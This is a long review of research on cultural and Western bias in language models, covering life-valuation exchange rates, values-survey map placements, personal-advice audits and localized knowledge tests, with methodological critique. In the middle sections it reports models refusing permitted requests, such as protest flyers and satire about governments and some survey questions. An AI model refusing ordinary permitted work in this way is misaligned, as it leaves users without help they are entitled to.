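The Chinese models mentioned brands of every kind more often, so they did not mention fewer Western brands. The difference was that they also included Chinese brands.

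### Can developers remove the bias?

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is a structural feature of generative AI, not an error that engineers can correct. Training text reflects centuries in which a few rich countries produced most of the books, maps and statistics. Adding data or measuring fairness doesn't change who wrote the existing text. They recommend remedies such as paying to digitize local archives and reporting how well models cover each region, which they think would reduce the harm without removing its causes.

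The audit can't establish this, because it covers one model and the researchers did not try to change it. Some of their results suggest that developers have considerable influence. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as which people are uglier or more stupid, and least common for questions about safety or corruption. Kerche and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later training caused the difference. If so, training can suppress a ranking, though the underlying association may remain and show up in answers to other questions.

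Retraining can also change the choices themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in situations outside the training. The experiment concerned American politics, so it doesn't prove that the same method would work for rankings of countries. Chinese and international models also differ in how often they mention Chinese brands, which suggests that the size of a lean depends on how developers build a model. Today's gaps aren't necessarily fixed, even though it may be impossible to train a model that treats every place evenly.

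### Weighing lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues' better-known result seems to contradict a preference for the West. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones.

GPT-4o did not state these numbers. The researchers showed it two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, A or B. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much the model values each outcome, that best explained the choices. In their method, the utility of outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*ₓ with standard deviation *σ*ₓ. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

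*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and if the fraction inside the brackets is 1, the probability is 84%.

For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate is the number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life. If both countries have the same slope *a*, and one Japanese life has a utility 0.7 higher than one American life, this number is *e* raised to the power 0.7 ÷ *a*. That is about 2 American lives with a slope of 1, and about 10 with a slope of 0.3. A modest difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model is not very sensitive to the number of lives.

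The question also allowed no neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* repeated the comparison with two rating scales. A four-point scale that forced a preference produced a hierarchy of countries like the one Mazeika and colleagues found. A five-point scale, which let the model rate the lives as equally valuable, produced very different results. The hierarchy may reflect how the model breaks ties more than what it would do if it could treat people equally.

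Even if the exchange rates were exact, they wouldn't conflict with the other audits, because how much a model values a person's life is separate from how smart it rates that person's country or which university it recommends. A model might favour people in poorer countries because they seem to need more help, as some models did in *Need or Reputation?*, and still assume that its users are American. Need can't fully explain the exchange rates, though, since Japan is rich.

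### Criticizing leaders

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, also reports a result that seems to count against a preference for the West. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones.

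Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) presented this as a contrast between the West and autocracies, but the Board grouped the places by whether the authorities actively enforce laws against criticizing them. It chose five where they do (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where they don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Only the United Kingdom and the United States are Western on the lists that most cultural audits use. The models also refused requests about Taiwan unusually often, although it has strong protections for free speech.

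The averages combine models with very different refusal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board's figures for some other models conflict. For example, the Board writes that GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about permissive places, but its table implies about 31%.

Refusing to write a flyer is not a sign of approval. Some refusals mentioned local laws or the danger to protesters, which don't read like praise, though the Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show what caused a refusal.

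The Board also asked the models directly for opinions. When the models gave a clear yes or no, they were more likely to say the user should support a government with permissive speech laws. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government. Of the 232 answers that advised against such protests, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against protests in permissive places.

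The result on support suggests a preference for the democracies, while the refusals seem to favour the autocracies. Both follow the Board's grouping of places by speech law, so neither measures a preference for or against Western culture. A test for that preference would have to compare places with similar speech laws, such as Britain and Japan, and ask for the same flyer about each government.

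## Comparing the model's values with human surveys

Rankings show only how a model judges countries. Survey comparisons test whether the model's own stated values resemble those of any country, usually with questions from the World Values Survey. Since 2023, these studies have mostly found the closest match in rich Western countries. It is less clear how precise the match is, or whether it predicts the advice a model will give about a personal problem such as a family conflict.

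### Placing a model on the cultural map

Many of these studies use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. It plots each country as a point on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right, and the vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). Broadly, survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values stress tolerance, trust and having a say. Traditional values give more weight to religion, national pride and obedience than secular-rational values do.

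Both axes come from the same ten survey items, which Tao and colleagues (2023) also put to models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Eight are single questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indices of whether people rank goals such as free speech above stable prices, and whether they want children to learn independence rather than obedience.

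Principal component analysis turns the ten answers into two coordinates. It finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between countries, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation. To place a model, a tester subtracts the average for all countries from each of the model's answers, divides by the standard deviation between countries, and adds up the results using the same weights. The tester then scales and shifts the sums to fit the published map. In one recent version, the horizontal position is 1.81 times the first sum, plus 0.38.

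Suppose countries' average ratings of homosexuality, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2, and that the question has a weight of 0.4 in the first sum. A model that answers 10 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 to the sum and moves the model 1.81 units to the right. No country could move that far on this question, because some people in every country give lower ratings, which pull the national average below 10. A model that answers 10 every time can therefore end up beyond every country on the map.

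The prompt also has to tell the model to answer as a human. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found that without this instruction, models switched between answering as a human and as a program. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. A tester who averaged these answers would record a moderate view of leisure that the model never expressed.

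### Early comparisons

Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the map and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They attributed this to the make-up of the training text. When they told the models which country to answer for, the match improved for some countries but got worse for others.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables from the survey and sampling the model 1,000 times per question. The nations whose answers were closest to the model's were the United States and Uruguay, and the most distant included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

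For each nation, they then calculated how strongly its average answers correlated with the model's. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, this similarity correlated at −0.70 with cultural distance from the United States. The more a nation's culture differed from America's, the less its people's answers tended to resemble the model's. As noted earlier, using this distance to explain survey answers is partly circular.

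The result also doesn't show that culture is the cause. The similarity correlated at 0.85 with the Human Development Index, 0.85 with the logarithm of GDP per person and 0.69 with internet access. Wealth therefore predicted the similarity at least as well as cultural distance did, and trying to separate the two requires a regression like the one by Qi and colleagues.

A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to any other nation's and still be very different from them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to their main components, the model resembled rich Western nations on the first two but was unlike any nation on the third and fourth.

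### How much the position depends on the prompt

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad tested how stable such positions are. They gave the ten map questions, in English, to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Arabic-adapted AceGPT, and several small open models from the United States, Europe and China.

Every prompt told the model that it was a human being. There were 30 versions, which combined ten ways of describing the person, such as typical or average, with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The researchers also repeated one neutral version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which words a program draws when its choice is partly random. For each model and question, they calculated

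noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across seeds + SD across wordings) ÷ SD between models

where SD is the standard deviation of the answers. The last term uses each model's average answer to the question. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the cultural signal, and they treat a ratio above 1 as a failed measurement.

To see how the ratio behaves, suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 1.1 across wordings, so the noise is 1.5. The table shows the ratio for two invented sets of five models, both of which include this one:

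| | Average answers of the five models | SD between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Models mostly agree | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.71 | 2.1 |

The model's answers are the same in both rows, and it fails in the second only because the other models give similar answers. If the average for all countries were 8, all five models in that row would clearly rate God as less important than people do, yet the ratio would suggest that the measurement had failed. If the models' averages were identical, the ratio would be infinite.

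A high ratio therefore means that the question can't reliably distinguish one model from another, though a position the models share may still be more than noise. To judge whether it is, a tester would have to compare the noise with the spread between countries, or with the distance between the models and a particular country.

The formula is also stricter than usual because Nguyen and Ahmad add the sources of noise together as an upper bound, which gives 1.5 in this example. Independent sources normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 1.17. The count of failures is therefore probably somewhat too high. The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas a model's position on the map averages ten wordings and is more stable.

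The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, where a case is one model answering one question, and exceeded 2 in 14. These are the positions of the ten models that the researchers could place, using the neutral tone:

| Model | Self-expression (horizontal) | Secular-rational (vertical) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
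| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |

All ten models, including the four from Chinese developers, are in the self-expressive half of the map. They have no common position on the traditional-secular axis. Four are on the traditional side, and two of the Qwen models are above the top edge of the map as the researchers drew it. The models therefore share only a lean towards self-expression, which is half of what usually places a country near Protestant Europe on this map.

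GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o mini under the same conditions, so larger models aren't always more stable. The noise figure for Claude is a lower limit because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed, so the researchers recorded its noise across seeds as zero.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. A precise statement such as "this model is closest to Denmark" could easily depend on the researcher's choice of tone. The broader finding that models lean towards self-expression depends less on tone. Mistral started at 3.66 on the horizontal axis, so even a shift of 2.4 units straight to the left would have kept it in the self-expressive half. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved models further towards self-expression and secular values. However,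 Claude and Gemma are close enough to the middle that a shift as large as Mistral's could move them into the other half.

A question can also have a low ratio even when one model's answers are unstable. The question about homosexuality had a fairly low median ratio of 0.57, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Phi-3 always answered 10. Claude's answer to the first wording differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes "sign flips", which makes them sound larger than they were, since any different number counted and the standard deviation was 1.2 points on the ten-point scale.

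Two models had no position because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer those about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT refused the one about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so the missing answers aren't a random part of the data. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT tended to refuse the original question, which asks how important God is. The median ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

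### Does the survey create the Western lean?

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the lean reflects training text less than the way researchers have given models the survey, as ten questions in English reduced to two dimensions. They argue that if training text were the main cause, models built for other regions should be closer to those regions on the map. AceGPT has no position on the map because it refused to answer one question. When the researchers filled in a neutral value for that answer, its position was about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asia and Eastern Europe and not near any Arab country. The three Qwen models were trained heavily on Chinese text, but all are in the self-expressive half of the map.

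This is weak evidence against the training-text explanation. AceGPT is an existing model that was later trained on Arabic text, so most of its training text was probably not Arabic. Its estimated position is also the furthest from the self-expressive end of any model in the study, which is the direction that explanation predicts. Chinese developers also use a lot of English text, and the models received every question in English. To show that the survey is responsible, the researchers would have had to test the same models with different questions or in another language. They did not, and they say the lean might disappear under other conditions.

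Other studies give their view more support. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models 63 questions from two surveys and found fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive answers on some, such as social tolerance. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found models close to the middle of nearly all the scales it used, whichever country they were supposed to represent. The size of the lean depends on the questions. Two of the ten questions behind the map are about homosexuality and abortion, so a model that gives strong answers on those and mild ones on everything else would be far to the right on the map, but could look unremarkable in a survey about work or the economy.

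The map can't fully explain the lean, though, because Atari and colleagues found a similar one with 262 variables, and also in tasks that don't ask for opinions. In one task, the model picked the two most closely related items from a list such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in Western countries tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people in many other places tend to choose hair and shampoo, which go together in use. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The model was an older one, and it answered in English, which might partly explain the result.

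In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a better benchmark for the noise, the variation between countries. They took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries and put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. They then changed only the format of the questions for five models, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an option instead of its number. This often shifted the answers by more than 0.114. On a four-point scale, a shift of that size is equivalent to about a third of the answers moving by one option.

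This weakens claims about national resemblance more than the ratio by Nguyen and Ahmad does, because it compares the noise with real differences between countries. But part of the problem is easy to fix by asking every question with the options in both orders.

Khan and colleagues also questioned whether a match on some values predicts a match on others. They grouped models with countries using only some of the six cultural dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from workplace surveys. The groupings were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions the researchers used. A model that resembles Sweden on questions about religion may therefore not resemble it on questions about authority, so researchers should name the topics they tested rather than make a general claim about "Swedish values".

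### From survey answers to advice

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, such as what to do about their parents, but few ask them survey questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audits how Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to requests for advice.

The audit used ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad, and in another, a family is already planning a marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. The users supposedly came from ten countries. For the United States, the prompt was in English and named no country. For each of the other nine, there were three versions: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that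 sentence. The three models tested produced 840 answers in total.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged their ratings and subtracted a survey figure for the user's country, which it had also put on a scale from 1 to 5. A positive gap means that the advice was more individualist than the survey would suggest. The average gap was 0.76 points, with 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. These are the results for three of the countries:

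| Country | Average rating of the advice | Average survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.43 |

Nigeria had the largest gap, and Japan was the only country with a negative one. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models apply an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society. But the advice for Japanese users was on the individualist side of the scale, and more individualist than the advice for Indian users. The gap is negative because the survey figure for Japan is so high.

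That figure is doubtful. The audit gives Japan exactly 5.00 for accepting divorce and Nigeria exactly 1.00, and describes these values as the ends of the survey's answer scale. A national average can reach the end of the scale only if everyone in the sample gives the same extreme answer. The numbers look more like the highest and lowest averages among a group of countries, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. If so, they are not in the same units as the ratings of the advice, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful distance.

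The audit may also have used the wrong survey questions. According to its figures, Indians accept divorce slightly more than Germans and clearly more than Americans, which is hard to believe. It cites question 45 for divorce and question 31 for obedience, but Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, who used the same wave of the survey, place the questions about what is justifiable between 178 and 193, and those about the qualities children should learn between 7 and 17. Until someone checks which questions the audit used, the gaps for Nigeria, India and Japan are not reliable estimates.

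Even the right survey questions would match the dilemmas only loosely. For example, when a user's family objects to therapy, the audit compares the model's advice with how religious the country is. But a model that tells someone who has had severe anxiety for a year to follow a doctor's recommendation may be giving medical advice rather than expressing individualism.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey, so they are more useful. Advice to Americans who wrote in English without naming a country averaged 4.2, and the averages for the other countries ranged from 3.0 for India to 4.2 for Germany. The models therefore adjusted their advice for some users, but it was rarely on the collectivist side. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how far the advice favoured personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. The prompt told both judges which country the user came from, which could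 have influenced their ratings, and the two judges' ratings were only moderately correlated (0.58).

The dilemmas lean towards individualist advice because, in most of them, the user already wants the individualist option and the family opposes it. For example, the student hates the degree the parents chose, and the newly married woman does not want to give up her career. A model that always sides with the user would therefore score high on individualism, whatever its values.

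A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by reversing the roles, so that the student wants to finish the degree for the parents' sake while friends insist on dropping out. If the model supports the student's choice in both versions, it is agreeing with the user. If it recommends dropping out in both, the case for an individualist lean is much stronger.

### Changing the language or naming a country

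If a model's answers lean Western in English, naming the country in the prompt helps more than asking in the local language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put their 63 questions to models in 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. For each of 23 questions from the World Values Survey, they correlated the models' answers across countries with people's answers. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt was in the local language and also asked for the perspective of a person from that country, and 0.44 when it asked for that perspective in English.

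The order is slightly different for whole countries. When the researchers compared all 23 of the model's answers for a country with its people's answers, prompting in the local language alone gave an average correlation of 0.47. Naming the country raised this to 0.57 in the local language and 0.55 in English, so the prompt's language made little difference when the prompt named the country.

Neither change removed the lean. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers usually correlated best with those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian person's answers, the resulting answers correlated at 0.72 with American answers and only 0.20 with Indian ones. Asking for an Arab person's answers produced a higher correlation with Indian answers, at 0.57.

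Japan belongs to this group because Japanese respondents' survey answers resemble those from the other three countries. As with CROQ, counting Japan simply as non-Western would make the models look more balanced than they are.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used language as the only clue to the user's nationality, because real users rarely state it. They asked three Gemma and three OpenAI models to imagine a survey of several people on a topic and write the responses. They compared the share of responses in favour with the share in real surveys. They looked for a US-centred bias, meaning responses closer to American opinion than to opinion in the countries where people speak the language.

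All six models had this bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Danish has far fewer speakers than Dutch, so the amount of text in a language is unlikely to explain the order by itself. Better performance in a language didn't reliably lead to a closer match with public opinion. OpenAI's models tended to match Dutch opinion less closely as their language skills improved.

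Noise limits these results too. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human answers from one country, the samples correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. The models' answers on the same topics were much less consistent from one set of prompts to the next, and more consistent models matched human opinion better. The highest correlation between a model and any population was only about 0.4, so a model can match American opinion better than Dutch opinion and still match both poorly.

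In the advice audit, language had little effect once the prompt named the country. Claude's and Gemini's advice shifted in opposite directions by only 0.14 points each, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant change. These differences don't depend on the doubtful survey figures, but the audit used machine translation, which may have changed how formal or urgent a dilemma sounded.

### What a national average leaves out

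All these comparisons treat a country as if it had one set of values. If half the people in a country rate abortion 1 and the other half rate it 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country where half answer 5 and half answer 6. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half would match both averages, although nobody in the first country agrees with it. Comparing the full spread of answers avoids this problem, as Qi and colleagues did with the Wasserstein distance.

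Differences in values within a country can be almost as large as those between countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on ten basic values. The average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. The comparison may make national differences look too small, since all four cultures are Asian and three share a Confucian history. Small groups also differ more by chance, which may inflate the within-culture figure. Still, a model that matches a national average could fit young people in that country well and older people badly. When the researchers had models answer as members of each culture, the models' answers were mostly closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people.

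Yao and colleagues also asked their participants to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as a family conflict. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights, but put self-direction well ahead in decisions about a person's own life.

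If people's questionnaire answers predict so little about what they put first in a given situation, a model's answers are unlikely to predict its advice much better. Someone who needs to know how a model treats Nigerian users with family problems should collect its advice on such problems and compare it with what a varied group of Nigerians would advise.

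## Finding the cause: missing knowledge or later training

When a user in Peru asks a legal question in Spanish and a model cites an American law, the model may not have learned the Peruvian law, or it may have learned it but answer as if the user were American. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking again and naming Peru. Comparing the base model with its instruction-tuned version then shows whether the preference for American answers was already present after pretraining.

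### Naming the country

If a model still answers wrongly when the question names Peru, it lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked this on all 32 LocQA models with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then calculated the share of each model's errors in which it gave the American answer.

More accurate models tended to have a larger share of errors that leaned American. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those above 70% accuracy. The researchers conclude from this that the American lean is more than a fallback for missing knowledge.

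The American share of a model's errors can grow even as the number of American errors falls. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 6 of its 30 errors are American. A better model gets 90 right, and 4 of its 10 errors are American. The share doubles from 20% to 40%, but users of the better model see fewer American errors.

The share also needs a baseline. Some LocQA questions, such as whether drivers may turn right on a red light or whether carrying pepper spray is illegal, have only two likely answers. Where the local answer differs from the American one, any wrong answer to these questions is the American answer, even if the model guessed. If strong models make most of their remaining mistakes on such questions, the share of their errors that match the American answer will rise even without a preference for the United States. Questions with many possible answers, such as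 when the constitution was signed, would give better evidence.

Veselovsky and colleagues offered models two options, one American and one local, so a model that guesses picks the local one half the time. These are the shares of local answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

| Questions | Only the language as a clue | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 91% |
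| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing set of cultural questions | 75% | 86% |

The model chose the local city less than half the time when the prompt didn't name the country, but made no mistakes when it did. That is clear evidence of an American default, but the test requires only very basic knowledge, such as that Istanbul is in Turkey. On CulturalBench, which requires more knowledge, the gap was 11 points.

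The gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, which is reasonable when nothing shows where the user lives.

Adding a single word from the culture, such as a local dish or currency, instead of naming the country also shrank the gap dramatically. But when models wrote the same short stories with and without a named country, naming the country made the stories more alike and, according to a judge model, more stereotypical. A prompt that names the country is therefore useful for testing what a model knows, but the output doesn't represent well what the model writes for people who live there.

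### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over prompts that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey", and subtracted the average over the same prompts without it:

*v* = average activation with the country − average activation without it

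They then added a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model answered questions that named no country. The share of local answers about cities rose from 43% to between 67% and 80%, depending on which prompts they used to compute *v*. A version computed only from questions about first names also made answers on the other topics more local. Subtracting *v* made the answers more American.

This is good evidence that the model has local knowledge and that a fairly general signal about the user's country affects whether the model uses it. The improvement was similar when each option came from a different culture. This suggests that *v* does not just mean "avoid the American answer", which could also have explained the improvement on the earlier questions because they all had an American option.

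Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, tried to list the knowledge a model draws on for an answer. Their method, CultureScope, starts with a question such as where Greeks like to go on holiday within Greece. If the model answers "Zakynthos", the researchers copy the activations for that answer into a second prompt that makes the model list related items. They then remove items that have little to do with the question.

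To measure how far the model blurs two cultures together, they compare how often each item appears for each culture with how often it would appear if culture made no difference. For an item with an observed count *g* and an expected count *E*, its distinctiveness is

*X* = (*g* − *E*)² ÷ *E* if *g* is greater than *E*, and 0 otherwise.

The flattening score from culture A to culture B is the sum of A's values of *X* over all items that are also distinctive of B. Suppose the model lists 100 items each for South Korea, China and the United States, and kimchi appears 12, 9 and 0 times. The expected count is 7 for each country, so *X* is 3.6 for South Korea, 0.6 for China and 0 for the United States. Kimchi adds 3.6 to the score from South Korea to China and 0.6 to the score from China to South Korea, but nothing to any score that involves the United States.

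In the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the strong links were often between neighbours, such as China and South Korea or Iran and Azerbaijan. Few distinctive items from other countries appeared under the United States or the United Kingdom. This doesn't rule out a Western lean, because the score gives little weight to items that appear for every culture, as pizza would if the model listed it for all of them.

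Yu and colleagues report a "Western-dominance bias", based on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct for other cultures. When models answered incorrectly, they gave more internal weight to options from "high-resource" cultures. But the researchers defined this group by how well resourced each culture's language is, so it includes Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The result therefore can't show a preference for the West. The effect on the answers was also small. Qwen2.5 7B chose the high-resource wrong option 20% of the time and each of the other wrong options 16% of the time, while Llama chose them 19% and 18% of the time.

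Missing knowledge seems to better explain the results for Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria. All three models were less accurate on questions about these places, and two showed no significant preference for the high-resource option when they were wrong. Yu and colleagues warn against interpreting this weaker bias as fairness, and recommend adding knowledge about such cultures instead of only trying to reduce bias.

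Models don't use all of their relevant knowledge, even when the country is named. Accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 points when the question was preceded by items that CultureScope had extracted from the model itself.

Chelombitko and colleagues' study of gods and myths is also a named-culture test. Each question names the mythology, so a wrong answer can't come from assuming the wrong culture. The largest Gemma 4 model chose the right name from a list 95% of the time but produced it without the list only 43%.

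Some of this difference is due to scoring. The answer key gives Thor as the supreme sky god of Norse mythology, although the researchers note that the chief sky god was Odin. A model that writes "Odin" is marked wrong, but in the multiple-choice version Thor is the only Norse option.

The multiple-choice errors show that models substituted one tradition for another. When models got a Roman figure wrong, they chose the Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with about 11% if the errors had been spread evenly. But this preference is within the classical Western tradition, so it is weak evidence of how models treat Finnish or Chinese myths.

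Models' scores also depend on the language of the question. Models scored 24 points higher in English than in Greek on Greek mythology, and 18 points higher in English than in Arabic on Egyptian mythology. They scored 7 points higher in Chinese on Chinese mythology and 6 points higher in Finnish on Finnish mythology, but these advantages are only slightly larger than the 4-point difference between two sets of English prompts about Mesopotamia. Accepting a correct answer in either language gave scores 8 points higher than using the better language alone. A tester should therefore ask in both languages before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

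### Knowledge tests that lean Western

The questions in a knowledge test can themselves be culturally skewed. In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) examined LAMA, an older benchmark in which models fill in the missing word of a factual sentence. Of the facts about people and places that they checked, 63.6% concerned the 21 countries they define as Western (Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). For X-FACTR, a multilingual benchmark, the figure was 62.7%. Both benchmarks draw on a collection limited to facts mentioned in the opening summaries of English Wikipedia articles.

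A model can score well on such a test despite knowing little about other countries. It can also score well by repeating a common answer. In the multilingual version of LAMA, a model that always answered "French" would get 60% of the questions about a person's native language right. The most common answer to the religion questions is non-Western, with Islam correct for 54% of the English ones. Models did well on the religion questions in some languages, but Keleg and Magdy could not tell whether the models knew the facts or had a bias that happened to match the correct answers.

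Their own benchmark, DLAMA, compares Western countries with the Arab world, Asia or South America, using up to 1,000 facts of each kind for each side. A multilingual version of BERT did better on Western facts, while models trained only on Arabic or Korean tended to do better on facts from their own region. The models are now old, but the design is still useful. However, the researchers gave priority to subjects with long Wikipedia articles, so the test is less informative about obscure people and places.

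A simple precaution for a named-country test is to calculate the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every country. If the American answer is right for 50% of the questions about Canada and 10% of those about Indonesia, the raw scores can't show which country the model knows better.

### Base models and their tuned versions

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share pretraining text, so a difference between them must come from later training or from the way the tester prompts them. To keep the prompts alike, Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both versions three sample questions before each LocQA question. The sample questions, such as 2 + 2, have answers that are the same everywhere.

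In every model family, the tuned version had a stronger American bias. Larger models also had a stronger bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Tuned models listed more answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in American bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuned models cover several countries to be helpful, and that the extra country is repeatedly the United States.

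The correlation could also be largely an artefact of LocQA's bias score, which rises when a model lists more answers. If a model gives three answers instead of one, each with a 20% chance of being American, the share of responses with an American answer rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, even though the model favours the United States no more than before.

LocQA shows that tuning makes American answers more common, but not that it makes models prefer them to other foreign answers. The judge only checked for the American answer and those of countries where people speak the language. A Hebrew response that listed the rules in Israel, the United States, Britain and India would therefore get the same result as one that listed only Israel and the United States. To test for a preference, the researchers would have to count how often other foreign countries appear.

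Over-representation of some countries within a language weakened after tuning. This is also consistent with longer lists, although the correlation with the number of answers was only 0.47 and not statistically significant.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the English questions from CROQ, where the model picks a place to write about. For the OLMo models, they could also test an intermediate version after supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from example answers. Their measure was again normalized entropy, which is higher when the mentions are spread more evenly. The last two columns convert it into the number of equally common places that would be just as spread out:

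| Model | Entropy, base | After supervised fine-tuning | Entropy, final | Equivalent places, base | Equivalent places, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 49 | 26 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 33 | 22 |
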